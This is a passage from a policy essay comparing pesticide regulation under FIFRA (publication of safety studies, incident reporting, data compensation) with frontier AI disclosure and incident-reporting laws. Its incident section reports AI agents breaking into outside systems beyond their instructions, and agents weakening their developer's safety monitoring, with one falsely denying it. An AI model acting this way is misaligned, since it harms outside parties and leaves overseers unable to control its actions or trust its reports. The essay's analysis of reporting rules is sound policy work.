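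Controlled access should add to publication rather than replace it. An agency can share only what it holds, and the three states with frontier AI laws don't routinely collect unredacted evaluation reports. Vetting could also exclude the person most likely to find a mistake. The academics who reanalyzed the chlorpyrifos data used freedom of information law and did not need to be on an approved list.

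Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to have deeper access, including to model internals, company records and staff. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, or use AI to summarize it. The public would get a summarized or redacted report, while company boards and sometimes regulators would get the full one. The proposal defines four levels of assurance and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, with the top two not yet feasible.

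Navaie also proposes four levels of disclosure, but for research papers. In a pilot review of ten papers on AI alignment, he found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers reviewed by one person are weak evidence, but the result gives little reason to expect outside checking to become routine unless it is required.

Tiered disclosure systems can gradually become more secretive, because officials take less risk by restricting a document than by releasing it. The law should therefore specify a minimum set of test data that is always available to everyone.

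### A sample clause

A legislature could combine these ideas in a short provision:

> (a) A developer that releases a frontier model shall publish the objectives, methods, results and significance of each safety test of the model and its prerelease versions, for every combination of safeguards tested. It may not withhold this information as a trade secret. (b) The developer need not publish weights or training methods unless the agency finds that the public needs the information to avoid a serious risk. (c) The developer may withhold test questions and exact prompts while it still uses them, and any passage that would substantially help someone cause serious harm. It shall publish a description of what it withholds, as full as is safe, and send the agency the complete text with its reasons for withholding it. (d) The agency shall decide within 30 days whether the developer may withhold the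 material. It may let approved researchers read the withheld material and publish their conclusions.

Other provisions would set minimum testing requirements and define "safety test" to include tests that developers also use for quality control. Because developers run so many automated tests, they should be allowed to report routine ones in a data table.

Under this clause, OpenAI would have to publish its risk ratings for GPT-6.2 and explain what results would have changed them. It would have to report the Bio-Probe score with the number of experiments and the uncertainty. It would also have to disclose how Astra behaved in each safeguard configuration, including the early version that rarely refused, so the public would not have to rely on SecureBio for this.

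The Bio-Probe questions and EUREKA-Bench tasks could stay secret until OpenAI stopped using them. Transcripts would be public except for passages that revealed questions still in use or gave dangerous help. One evaluation in the card had Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Readers would learn how much of the work Astra completed, but the agency might let OpenAI withhold steps that would also work on a pathogen.

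## Reporting harm after sale: pesticide and AI incidents

Tests done before sale miss some harms, so pesticide companies must keep telling EPA about harm they learn of after registration. Anyone can now look up many of these reports online. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws requiring AI developers to report incidents, but the reports stay confidential. California's law also covers so few incidents that none of the best-known cases of 2026 clearly qualified.

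### What a pesticide company must report

Section 6(a)(2) of FIFRA requires a registrant to send EPA any further factual information it has about its pesticide's "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment," where "environment" includes people and animals. The details are in a federal rule, *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information* (eCFR).

If a woman phones a manufacturer and says that its bug spray left her struggling to breathe, the company must report the call as long as it knows, or could find out, where this happened, which product she used and whom to contact. This applies even if the company doesn't believe her. With a few exceptions, such as minor skin irritation that the label already warns about, a company can leave a complaint unreported only if it has facts that clearly establish that the person wasn't exposed or wasn't harmed.

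The rule also covers adverse laboratory findings. A company has 30 days to report a toxicity study that finds harm in a different organ or species, or at a lower dose, than earlier studies did. If it ends such a study early, it must tell EPA and explain why. It must also report a study of people that suggests a link between the pesticide and illness, even if it thinks the link is insignificant. An AI law could usefully copy the provision on abandoned studies, because a developer that stops an evaluation after alarming early results may have no finished study to publish.

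The rule treats a company as knowing something as soon as any employee or agent who works on the product's development, testing, sale or registration learns of it, so a company can't avoid these duties by keeping its managers uninformed. The duties generally continue for five years after the company gives up or transfers the registration.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity:

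- 15 days for an allegation that someone died;
- up to 60 days for other serious cases, such as an illness that needed treatment, the death of 1,000 schooling fish, or water contaminated above a federal limit;
- up to 150 days for everything else.

The two longer deadlines let companies collect incidents in batches. For the 150-day group, a company need only report the number of incidents for each product at each level of severity, and it chooses the level itself. This group includes minor rashes, but also pet deaths and claims that an illness may appear years later.

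Late and missing reports are violations of FIFRA, according to EPA's *PRN 98-3*, a guidance notice for registrants. EPA can enforce the Act with civil and criminal penalties, as Fisher, Winik and colleagues (1994) explain in *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*. EPA also controls the registration, so a company has good reason to maintain good relations with the agency.

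### What EPA publishes, and how far to trust it

EPA has kept incident reports in a database since 1992. Until July 2023, it generally released them only in response to Freedom of Information Act requests or as summaries in pesticide reviews. It then posted ten years of data and promised monthly updates (EPA 2023).

An entry for an individual incident can include the date, place, product, severity and a short description. An entry from a batch contains only the product and severity. EPA removes personal information. A company can claim part of an incident report as confidential but must use the same procedure as for a safety study.

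EPA's *About the Incident Data System (IDS)* says the agency has "limited confidence" in the accuracy of its incident data. EPA doesn't routinely check whether the pesticide caused the reported harm. The same incident can appear several times if several people report it, and each later update appears as a new incident.

A high count can therefore mean that a product is dangerous, or only that many people use it. According to the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, the database contained 7,136 glyphosate incidents when EPA released it, and 4,412 of them involved harm to people. But farmers use so much glyphosate that these figures can't show whether it is riskier than a less widely used weedkiller.

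Many incidents never reach the database. *Acute Occupational Pesticide-Related Illness and Injury* (2016), a federal report based on data from health departments in 12 states, lists 2,606 cases among workers from 2007 to 2011, or about 520 a year. The Synergist's *NIOSH* describes the data as an underestimate. An EPA study from the early 1990s had suggested that doctors nationwide treated 10,000 to 20,000 pesticide poisonings a year, according to Farmworker Justice (2013). The two figures cover different places and decades, and neither is a count of company reports, so they can't show how many incidents the database misses, but they suggest that the number is large.

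Even poor data can be useful when a pattern is strong. GAO found in 1995 that pesticide incident reports often contained too little information for EPA to judge whether a pesticide posed an unacceptable risk. But it also reported that EPA had ended most household uses of arsenic ant baits after analyzing data from hospitals and poison control centers.

### The flea collar that drew 100,000 reports

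That problem was still unsolved decades later, when EPA had to decide whether Seresto, a flea collar that slowly releases two insecticides, was killing pets. EPA registered the collar in 2012 and received more than 100,000 incident reports about it over the next decade, including more than 2,500 reports of pet deaths (EPA Office of Inspector General, *The EPA Needs to Determine Whether Seresto Pet Collars Pose an Unreasonable Risk*, 2024).

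A 2016 review had already concluded that the collars "probably or possibly" caused 45% of the reported pet deaths. Little changed until March 2021, when Investigate Midwest and USA Today published the number of deaths and a House subcommittee began an investigation. In July 2023, EPA let the collar stay on the market but announced new label warnings, required the company to report incidents and sales every year, and limited the collar's approval to five years instead of the usual 15.

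EPA could not determine whether Seresto pet collars were to blame for the reported harm. Many of the 1,400 reports of deaths from 2016 through 2020 lacked critical details. In some nonfatal cases, symptoms eased when the owner removed the collar or returned when they put it back on, which is better evidence of a link than the number of reports. But companies normally report pet incidents in batches that omit such details. The EPA Office of Inspector General said in a podcast that EPA should be collecting the species, the symptoms and how the animal was exposed. EPA staff told the inspectors that the incident data were "unreliable," according to Investigate Midwest's *A federal watchdog told the EPA to determine whether Seresto pet collars* (2024).

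The Center for Biological Diversity credits public analysis of incident data for the safeguards. The timing supports this, since EPA had the reports for years and acted after the press coverage. For AI, the case also suggests collecting a few standard details about every incident, along with figures on how much people use the model. Usage figures matter because a hundred complaints from a thousand users is a far higher rate than a hundred from a billion.

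### AI reports are faster but cover less

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the definition requires serious harm. It covers death or injury after a model escapes control or someone steals or tampers with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which usually means more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

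The only category that doesn't require anyone to get hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must still show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

New York's RAISE Act will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, but Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a reporting duty. The EU's rules cover more types of harm. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and then a final report on its root cause.

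| | FIFRA | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What must be reported** | Alleged harm to people, animals, plants, water or property | Death or injury from loss of control or compromised weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception that defeats the developer's controls | Similar to California | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
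| **Deadline** | 15 days for an alleged human death; up to 60 or 150 days for the rest | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, from January 2027 | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Who gets the report** | EPA | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, any suitable authority, such as the police | New York's new AI office | AI Office |
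| **Does the public see it?** | Yes, though often only as a count | No | No | Not routinely |

A California report contains little beyond the date and nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state can share the report with legislators, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies.

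Californians will get only an annual summary that combines the incidents and hides the companies' names. Under the text that Counsel Stack reprints, the summary must also leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If only two or three incidents qualify in a year, the summary may have to be very vague to keep the companies anonymous.

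### How the rules would have applied in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to the radio station KQED.

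A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower version than his original bill. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law.

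By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The case that caused the most trouble with a government happened in Australia on June 19. An internal agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

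OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company didn't tell the Australian government until September 10. It emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach for another week. The prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long," as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

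SB 53 would probably not have required a report, for the same reason as in the Hugging Face case. The EU's Code might have, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from August 12, OpenAI would have had until August 17 to report. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. OpenAI could have argued that its internal agent was one of these.

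Even a law that covered the breach might not have helped Australia. The report would have been due well before OpenAI sent its email, on August 15 under a 72-hour deadline or August 27 under a 15-day deadline. But it would have gone to a regulator in New York, California or Brussels, and the regulator could have kept it confidential. A good rule would also require the developer to warn the owner of the affected system, which in this case still had the vulnerability.

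A rule modeled on FIFRA would have covered the breach, since any alleged property damage counts, but its deadline would have been far too long. Minor property damage falls into the 150-day group, so a company that learned of the breach on August 12 might not have had to report it until January. AI laws should copy the low threshold for reporting pesticide incidents but not the deadlines.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they did. Without deception, injuries or enormous damage, Anthropic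 probably had no duty under SB 53 to report any of the four cases to California.

Two cases that OpenAI described in October came closer to the threshold. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied doing so. This sounds like a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but the threshold also requires that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. The developer is the first to judge the risk, and if it decides the behavior falls short of the threshold, California officials may never hear about the incident. If OpenAI did file a report, the public has no right to see it.

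In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and write that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about them. Lowering the threshold would help, but a developer might run billions of automated tests, and officials can't read a long report on every small failure. FIFRA handles the volume of reports by accepting bare counts, which proved nearly useless for the flea collars. AI developers usually have a log of what the model did, so they could instead file a short standard record for each minor incident and save the full investigation for serious ones.

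### Incident data and trade secrets

Developers have a weaker claim to secrecy for incidents than for evaluations. A competitor might copy a new test, but it would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a report that another company's model broke into a health ministry's website. The incident has also already affected someone outside the company, who usually didn't agree to the risk. Other organizations may be able to protect themselves if they hear about it in time.

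Some details still need protection. The root-cause report that the EU requires could identify the training method that caused the model to misbehave, and a rival might find that valuable. A description of the break-in could help other attackers until the victim fixes the weakness. Incident reports can also contain customer information.

A law could make public what happened and give the root-cause analysis to the regulator in confidence. The public record would give the date, the model, whether the model was in testing or in public use, the harm, and what the developer changed afterward. Developers shouldn't be able to withhold any of this as a trade secret, as section 10(d) stops pesticide companies from withholding the results of a safety study. Technical details of the break-in could stay out of the public record until the victim had fixed the problem.

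### Would publicity make companies less candid?

A company that expects every report to make the news has reasons to report less. It can read the legal threshold narrowly, choose a lower severity level, describe the incident in two vague lines, or stop looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of old test and training runs, and SB 53's deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. If every discovery brought bad publicity, a less conscientious company might skip such a review, and then neither the regulator nor the victim would find out.

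Companies also worry that readers will misunderstand unverified reports. After EPA put its incident data online, Mondaq's *EPA Announces Reversal of Policy Regarding Availability of Pesticide Incident Information* said it was unclear how useful the reports were and advised companies to check what the database contained about their products. The concern is fair for a database that includes every allegation, but it is less serious for AI, because a developer can often check its logs to see whether the model did what someone claims.

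OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed embarrassing incidents that California didn't require them to report, so the prospect of publicity doesn't always deter companies from disclosing. But Hugging Face had already caught the intruders, and OpenAI may have expected the story to come out anyway. Companies that volunteer information are also unlikely to be the ones with the most to hide.

Pesticide reporting gives more reason to doubt that companies report more candidly when their reports are kept from the public. GAO criticized incident reports for lacking detail in 1995, and reports in the Seresto cases from 2016 through 2020 were also missing details. For decades, until EPA put its database online in 2023, the public rarely saw companies' reports, and the reports were still poor. Vague requirements probably hurt their quality more than publicity did, since the rules let companies submit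 counts instead of descriptions.

A lawmaker could still reduce the incentive to hide incidents. The law could require the developer to send a confidential report to the regulator and the victim within 72 hours, and the regulator could publish a version a month or two later, once the developer knew more. The law should penalize companies that report late or not at all, so that a company is always better off reporting an incident than concealing it. For near misses that affected nobody outside the company, the regulator could leave out the developer's name. Developers should also have to search their logs regularly for incidents, because otherwise they would be legally safest not looking.

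Employees can also report incidents that a company doesn't disclose. Kodama and Chen note that California protects workers from retaliation if they reasonably believe their employer has broken SB 53 and tell a government agency. An employee who knows about an unreported incident could come forward, but under the current definition, the company may not have broken the law by staying silent.

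## Paying the company whose data a competitor relies on

When a company cites a competitor's study to register its own product, FIFRA requires it to pay the competitor, and it may owe millions of dollars. FIFRA doesn't require payment for publication, so a toxicologist who gets the same study from EPA doesn't have to pay the company that commissioned it. That company may have a separate claim against the government if forced disclosure amounts to a taking of its property.

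AI developers don't need each other's test results to release a model, so a legislature that copied this rule would have to find something for them to pay for. The best candidate is probably a test that several developers need and none wants to fund alone.

### Exclusive use and data compensation

The payment rule is in section 3(c)(1)(F) of FIFRA, numbered 3(c)(1)(D) in older cases. It first gives the data's owner a period of exclusive use. For ten years after EPA first registers a product with a new active ingredient, it can't rely on the studies supporting that registration for a competitor's application without the owner's written permission. According to EPA, if the owner adds a new use in year seven, the studies supporting that use get only the remaining three years.

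An owner can gain up to three more years by registering the pesticide for minor uses, such as crops that few farmers grow. Each extra year requires three minor uses, all registered within seven years of the original approval. EPA can cut the extension short if the owner isn't selling the product for those uses.

For 15 years after a company submits a study, a competitor can rely on it without permission once any exclusive use has ended, but must offer to pay. After 15 years, anyone can cite the study for free. Studies that EPA orders after registration qualify for compensation but not for exclusive use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Satisfaction of Data Requirements and Protection of Data Submitters' Rights* also lets applicants cite published literature and government-funded studies for free, and a company gains no rights by submitting them.

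### From the offer to the award

A competitor can cite other companies' data in two main ways. Under the cite-all method, it relies on all the relevant data in EPA's files. This is quick, but *Think Before You Cite*, a guide by the law firm Taft, warns that the applicant may pay for redundant studies. Under the selective method, the applicant lists each data requirement and meets it with a study of its own, a specific study by someone else, or evidence that nobody has submitted such a study. This takes longer but limits what the applicant pays.

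EPA once required applicants to cite everything, even if they had enough data of their own. *Data Use and Compensation Under FIFRA* (Safir and Reagan, 1984) reports that the manufacturers' association challenged that policy and won.

The applicant must write to each company whose studies it wants to use. In the letter, it names the planned product and its active ingredients, and offers to pay and to start negotiating. It doesn't have to propose a price. It promises to pay only "to the extent required by" FIFRA, and EPA doesn't delay registration while the companies argue about the amount. The applicant can therefore sell its product for years before learning what the data will cost.

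If the companies haven't agreed on a price, or on a way to reach one, within 90 days, either can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency that helps settle disputes, to appoint an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision is final, and a court can review it only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes the clause in full in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985).

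A data owner that refuses to negotiate or arbitrate forfeits payment for the use of its data in that application. An applicant that refuses to take part, or that ignores the arbitration award, loses its application or registration. Before penalizing either company, EPA must give it 15 days to respond.

Since April 2021, EPA has posted forms that show whose data each newly approved product relies on. A data owner can use them to find competitors that cited its studies without offering to pay.

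Some offers never lead to a payment. In a 2016 case about the weedkiller atrazine, the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court held that an applicant's offers were revocable. The court noted that data owners often don't pursue companies that abandon their registrations, according to Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs* (2016).

### Setting a price without a formula

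FIFRA contains no method for arbitrators to use in setting the price. The 1972 version required "reasonable compensation for producing the test data" and had EPA settle disputes. A consultant advised the agency not to attempt a formula. EPA proposed some factors anyway, then withdrew them after heavy criticism. In 1977, the director of its pesticide office told Congress, "We frankly don't know how to do it." The following year, Congress deleted both the word "reasonable" and the reference to producing the data, and gave arbitrators the job of setting compensation. *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts this history.

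That case arose from the first award under the new system. PPG, a large chemical company, had registered its own version of the corn herbicide butylate by citing studies from Stauffer, the company that developed it. In 1983, the arbitrators put the cost of the relevant tests at $2.93 million and charged PPG half, or $1,465,000. They also charged a royalty of 15 cents, adjusted for inflation, on every pound of butylate PPG sold over ten years. Their main reason was that Stauffer's data had let PPG enter the market about five years sooner.

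*Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (Coil, 1986) estimates that the royalty would be about $14 million. In total, PPG would pay more than five times what the tests had cost. Stauffer still claimed the award was about $50 million too low.

Coil argues that arbitrators should divide only the cost of the tests. Congress introduced payment so that competitors could enter the market, and charging them for entering early restores part of the barrier to entry. The Justice Department warned in 1977 that data owners could use the payment rules to price their data out of reach of small manufacturers. An EPA judge limited payment to a share of the costs in the only two decisions under the 1972 rules.

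Owners reply that half the testing bill doesn't cover what they gave up. Stauffer had to wait to sell butylate while it ran tests and sought approval, a delay PPG avoided. The manufacturers' association complained in 1977 that competitors had "no obligations to support the failures." If a company tests four chemicals for $10 million each and only one reaches the market, a competitor that pays half the cost of testing that one contributes nothing toward the $30 million spent on the others.

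Some arbitrators have accepted a "risk premium," which presumably compensates for this. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell says in *Pesticide Data Compensation Under FIFRA* that it won the first award to take one into account. Crowell & Moring's *2018 Data Compensation Workshop Program Agenda* (2018) still listed the premium among the key arbitration issues.

The data owners' argument for being paid for competitors' early entry is stronger for old pesticides than for new ones. Butylate was too old to qualify for exclusive use, but the owner of a newer chemical has already had ten years in which competitors couldn't rely on its studies, so paying it for their early entry as well partly rewards it twice.

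PPG asked the court to throw out the award because the arbitrators had gone beyond sharing costs. The judge found that the statute set no standard for the arbitrators to violate and dismissed that part of the case, leaving PPG's separate fraud claims for later. The ruling allows a royalty but doesn't require one, so companies still can't predict which approach their arbitrators will take.

Even when arbitrators share only costs, they have to decide how to divide them. In a 1985 case about the insecticide ethion, FMC wanted an equal split and Tricon wanted one based on market share. Coil reports that the arbitrators treated both formulas as opening negotiating positions and adopted neither. They advised basing any market-share formula on expected future sales and including inflation and interest in the costs. Interest matters because an owner may have paid for a study long before a competitor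 cites it. At 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $1.63 million in a decade. The companies later settled.

Griffin, which sold the insecticide malathion, owed much more. It had cited 118 of Cheminova's studies, and in 2001 arbitrators ordered it to pay $13,264,090 plus interest, or about $112,000 a study. Griffin argued that it deserved a discount for its smaller market share. The arbitrators instead split the inflation-adjusted cost almost equally, based on each company's opportunity to sell, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002). The arbitration took about 18 months, and the arbitrators heard 16 witnesses.

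Taft reports that after arbitration, Drexel and Syngenta split the cost of Syngenta's atrazine data in proportion to their market shares and agreed to divide future costs the same way.

More guidance might make these disputes cheaper. Health Canada's (2024) proposed data-compensation agreement for pesticides has an article on compensation principles, which FIFRA lacks.

### An invented example

Suppose Alder Chemical spends $12 million testing a new insecticide. It submits the studies in January 2010, and EPA registers the product in January 2012. Two competitors, Birch and Cedar, want to sell the same chemical.

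| Date of the competitor's application | Can it rely on Alder's studies? |
|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2022 | Only with Alder's permission |
| January 2022 to January 2025 | Yes, if it offers to pay |
| After January 2025 | Yes, for free |

The paid period lasts only three years because exclusive use runs from registration, while the 15-year compensation period runs from submission. If EPA had taken five years to approve the product, there would have been no paid period.

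Birch and Cedar both apply in 2023. Alder expects to sell 12 million pounds a year, Birch 6 million, and Cedar 2 million. The arbitrators could divide the test cost equally among the three sellers. They could also add a royalty for early entry, as in the Stauffer case. In this example, the royalty is 20 cents a pound for ten years. The figures leave out interest and inflation.

| | Equal share of cost | Equal share plus royalty |
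|---|---|---|
| **Birch owes** | $4 million | $16 million |
| **Cedar owes** | $4 million | $8 million |
| **Alder receives** | $8 million | $24 million |

Alder would collect twice what it spent on the tests if it received the royalty, but would otherwise bear a third of the cost, the same as each competitor. Dividing the cost in proportion to expected sales would reduce Cedar's bill to $1.2 million, so a small seller has good reason to argue for that method. Cedar could also avoid paying anything by waiting until February 2025.

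### Why arbitrators can decide

Thirteen large companies challenged the arbitration system in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*. Article III of the Constitution gives federal judges life tenure and protects their pay so that they can decide cases independently. The companies argued that Congress couldn't assign the judges' work to arbitrators and bar courts from correcting almost any of the arbitrators' mistakes. A district court agreed and blocked the whole scheme for using and paying for data.

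In July 1985, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, although four justices did so for separate reasons. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, stressed that the right to payment came from FIFRA itself, not from state law, and was part of a program to protect public health. She reasoned that Congress could have charged later applicants a fee and used the money to subsidize the original testers, so it could also let the companies negotiate a price and send them to arbitration if they couldn't agree.

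O'Connor added that the scheme hardly needed the courts to enforce it, because EPA could cancel a registration. Only a company that had chosen to cite someone else's data could be ordered to pay, and it had accepted arbitration by offering to pay for the data.

The Court did not decide whether Congress had given the arbitrators too little guidance. A year later, the judge in PPG's case rejected that objection, partly because the arbitrators had no stake in the pesticide industry. In the Cheminova case, another judge on the same court held that a data owner can ask a court to enforce an award. If Cheminova could only have asked EPA to cancel Griffin's registration, Griffin might have kept the profits from three years of sales without paying for the data.

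### Sharing the cost of required tests

Bergeson and Hutton's *FIFRA—Chemical Testing Issues* explains what happens under section 3(c)(2)(B) when EPA decides that it needs more data to keep an existing pesticide on the market. EPA notifies every registrant of the pesticide. Each has 90 days to show that it is taking steps to get the data, and the companies can run the study together or share its cost. If they can't agree on terms within 60 days of telling EPA that they plan to cooperate, any of them can start arbitration. EPA can suspend the registration of a company that does nothing.

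The arbitrators' job is easier here because this section expressly refers to sharing the cost of developing data, which gives them little basis for awarding a royalty tied to early market entry. Coil recounts that smaller manufacturers wanted this provision so much that, in exchange, their trade association stopped opposing ten years of exclusive use.

Companies sometimes form a task force to produce the data, and the group can then claim compensation from later applicants. One such group, the Spray Drift Task Force, asked a judge to confirm an arbitration award in its dispute with Burlington Bio-Medical, according to a court decision on Leagle.

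Competitors that plan research together risk breaking antitrust law. Bergeson and Hutton describe the section of pesticide law as a limited exception, because it authorizes companies to develop data jointly after notifying EPA. When they wrote in 2005, no court had tested how far the exception went, and lawyers were careful not to rely on it too heavily.

### What AI developers could pay for

Even if a law required AI developers to get permission before releasing a model, one developer's test results would be of little use in assessing another's model. A single toxicity study can inform decisions about two pesticides with the same active ingredient because the products are similar enough. But two AI models can behave very differently, so evidence that one refuses to help with a weapon doesn't show that the other will refuse too.

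Developers could get more use out of each other's tests than each other's results. If a company spends $5 million on a suite of biology tasks with expert scoring, a competitor could run the suite on its own model and avoid most of that expense. A law could require the owner to license the suite for a fee. Running the same tests on both models would also make them easier to compare.

Compulsory licensing would be a poor choice. The owner would have to give a competitor test questions that are still in use, and the competitor could train its model on them. Arbitrators would have to settle the same argument over cost and value as in the Stauffer case. The most serious problem is that the fee would make good testing more expensive for a company that could legally choose a cheaper, weaker test.

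Voluntary licensing avoids some of these problems, especially if an independent evaluator runs the suite without showing it to competitors. If a regulator wants every developer to use a particular suite, it should buy the suite or commission its own. Developers could then use it for free, as pesticide applicants can with government-funded studies.

Exclusive use would do more harm than good for AI. Pesticide companies get it as a reward for developing a new chemical, and regulators can still require a competitor to run its own studies. A ten-year ban on relying on another AI developer's best safety test could leave competing models less well tested, and the ban would last years longer than the models.

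A company that builds a product on someone else's model has a better reason to cite another developer's results. The formulators' exemption in pesticide law covers a similar case. A company that buys a registered pesticide as an ingredient for its own product doesn't have to submit or cite the safety studies on what it bought. It therefore owes no separate data compensation, and the supplier can recover its testing costs through the price. The exemption generally doesn't cover tests of the finished product, and the supplier's label must allow the planned use.

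The same approach would suit a software company that builds a medical chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. The company already pays for the model, so it shouldn't have to pay again to cite the developer's tests. It would still need to test the chatbot, because new instructions, tools or further training can change how a model behaves. It should be allowed to rely on the developer's tests only for the uses and safeguards they covered. A developer that gives its model away can't recover testing costs through the price, but charging for the safety data would discourage people from using it.

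Joint funding is the most workable form of payment. A regulator could identify a missing test that several developers need, then give them 90 days to show that they are building it, alone or together. The best candidates are tests with large costs that stay the same whichever model is tested. For example, a trial of whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work needs a comparison group working without AI. Several developers could share that group, and each could pay for the part that tests its own model.

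If five developers split the $10 million cost of the comparison group equally, each pays $2 million. If a sixth joins later, it pays an equal share of about $1.67 million, and each of the others gets back about $333,000. Splitting the cost in proportion to revenue would be easier on smaller developers but could cause disputes about which revenue to count. The state laws already exempt smaller companies from most duties, so an equal split may be fair enough.

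Every developer that the law covers should contribute, whether or not it cites the trial. Otherwise, a company could avoid paying by using a worse test. The simplest way to collect the money is through regulatory fees like those in the New York and Illinois laws. This resembles the fee-and-subsidy system that O'Connor said Congress could have chosen for pesticides. It would also avoid long arbitrations. Griffin learned what it owed three years after it got its registrations, and a frontier model may be obsolete after a wait that long.

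Sharing tests also removes an independent check on the results. Safir and Reagan note that in 1972 a Senate committee defended separate testing by each pesticide company as "a double check on the original test procedures." The fraud at Industrial Bio-Test showed how many products can depend on one bad laboratory. A mistake in a shared AI trial could likewise mislead every developer, so developers should keep running their own tests. They would also need a narrow antitrust exception that lets them plan the shared test together but not discuss prices or release dates.

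## What competitors could gain from disclosed AI safety data

If an AI developer publishes its safety tests, competitors might copy them or learn something about the model that helps them build a better one. Pesticide companies raised similar objections in the 1970s, and Congress handled each differently. AI developers have less to lose than pesticide companies did, because a company can't use test results from someone else's model to show that its own is safe. The main exceptions are reusable tests and large collections of transcripts.

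### Four ways to benefit from someone else's study

A pesticide company that obtains a competitor's rat study could cite it instead of running its own. It could also use the study to learn how toxic the competitor's chemical is, look for clues about how the competitor makes it, or get a registration from a foreign government.

FIFRA's rules on exclusive use and payment limit what data a competitor can cite in the United States. The exclusions in section 10(d) keep manufacturing processes and inert ingredients secret, and section 10(g) is meant to keep studies from companies that would use them abroad. A competitor can still learn what the chemical does to rats, because disclosure is meant to make those results public.

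FIFRA doesn't stop a company that sells only in the United States from requesting a competitor's study, though the company must follow the payment rules if it uses the study for a registration. Safir and Davis note that competitors might also use a study to learn about a company's research plans or techniques.

A company can also lose sales because its study shows that the product is harmful. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished this from losing an advantage over competitors, since sales fall because customers value the pesticide less. A disclosure law shouldn't protect companies from this kind of loss.

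| What a competitor gains | What pesticide law does about it | How much it matters for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the cost of tests | Exclusive use, then payment | Little for results, more for reusable tests |
| Learns what the product can do | Nothing | Little, if it can already use the model |
| Learns how the company makes the product | Protects manufacturing processes and inert ingredients | Little, if training methods stay secret |
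| Enters foreign markets | Section 10(g) | Very little, because results don't carry over to another model |

### The promise under section 10(g)

EPA can make a company offer payment before citing a competitor's study, but it has no power over registrations in other countries. Publishing a study could therefore affect its owner's position in every market. Justice O'Connor pointed out in *Monsanto* that if EPA only used a study internally, the owner's position in foreign markets would not change.

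Section 10(g) of the federal pesticide law bars EPA from knowingly giving a company's data to anyone who works for a business that makes, sells or distributes pesticides outside the United States, or to anyone who intends to pass the data to such a business. This includes American companies that also sell abroad. Under the U.S. Code, EPA can still release the data if the owner agrees, or in a public proceeding on whether the pesticide causes unreasonable harm.

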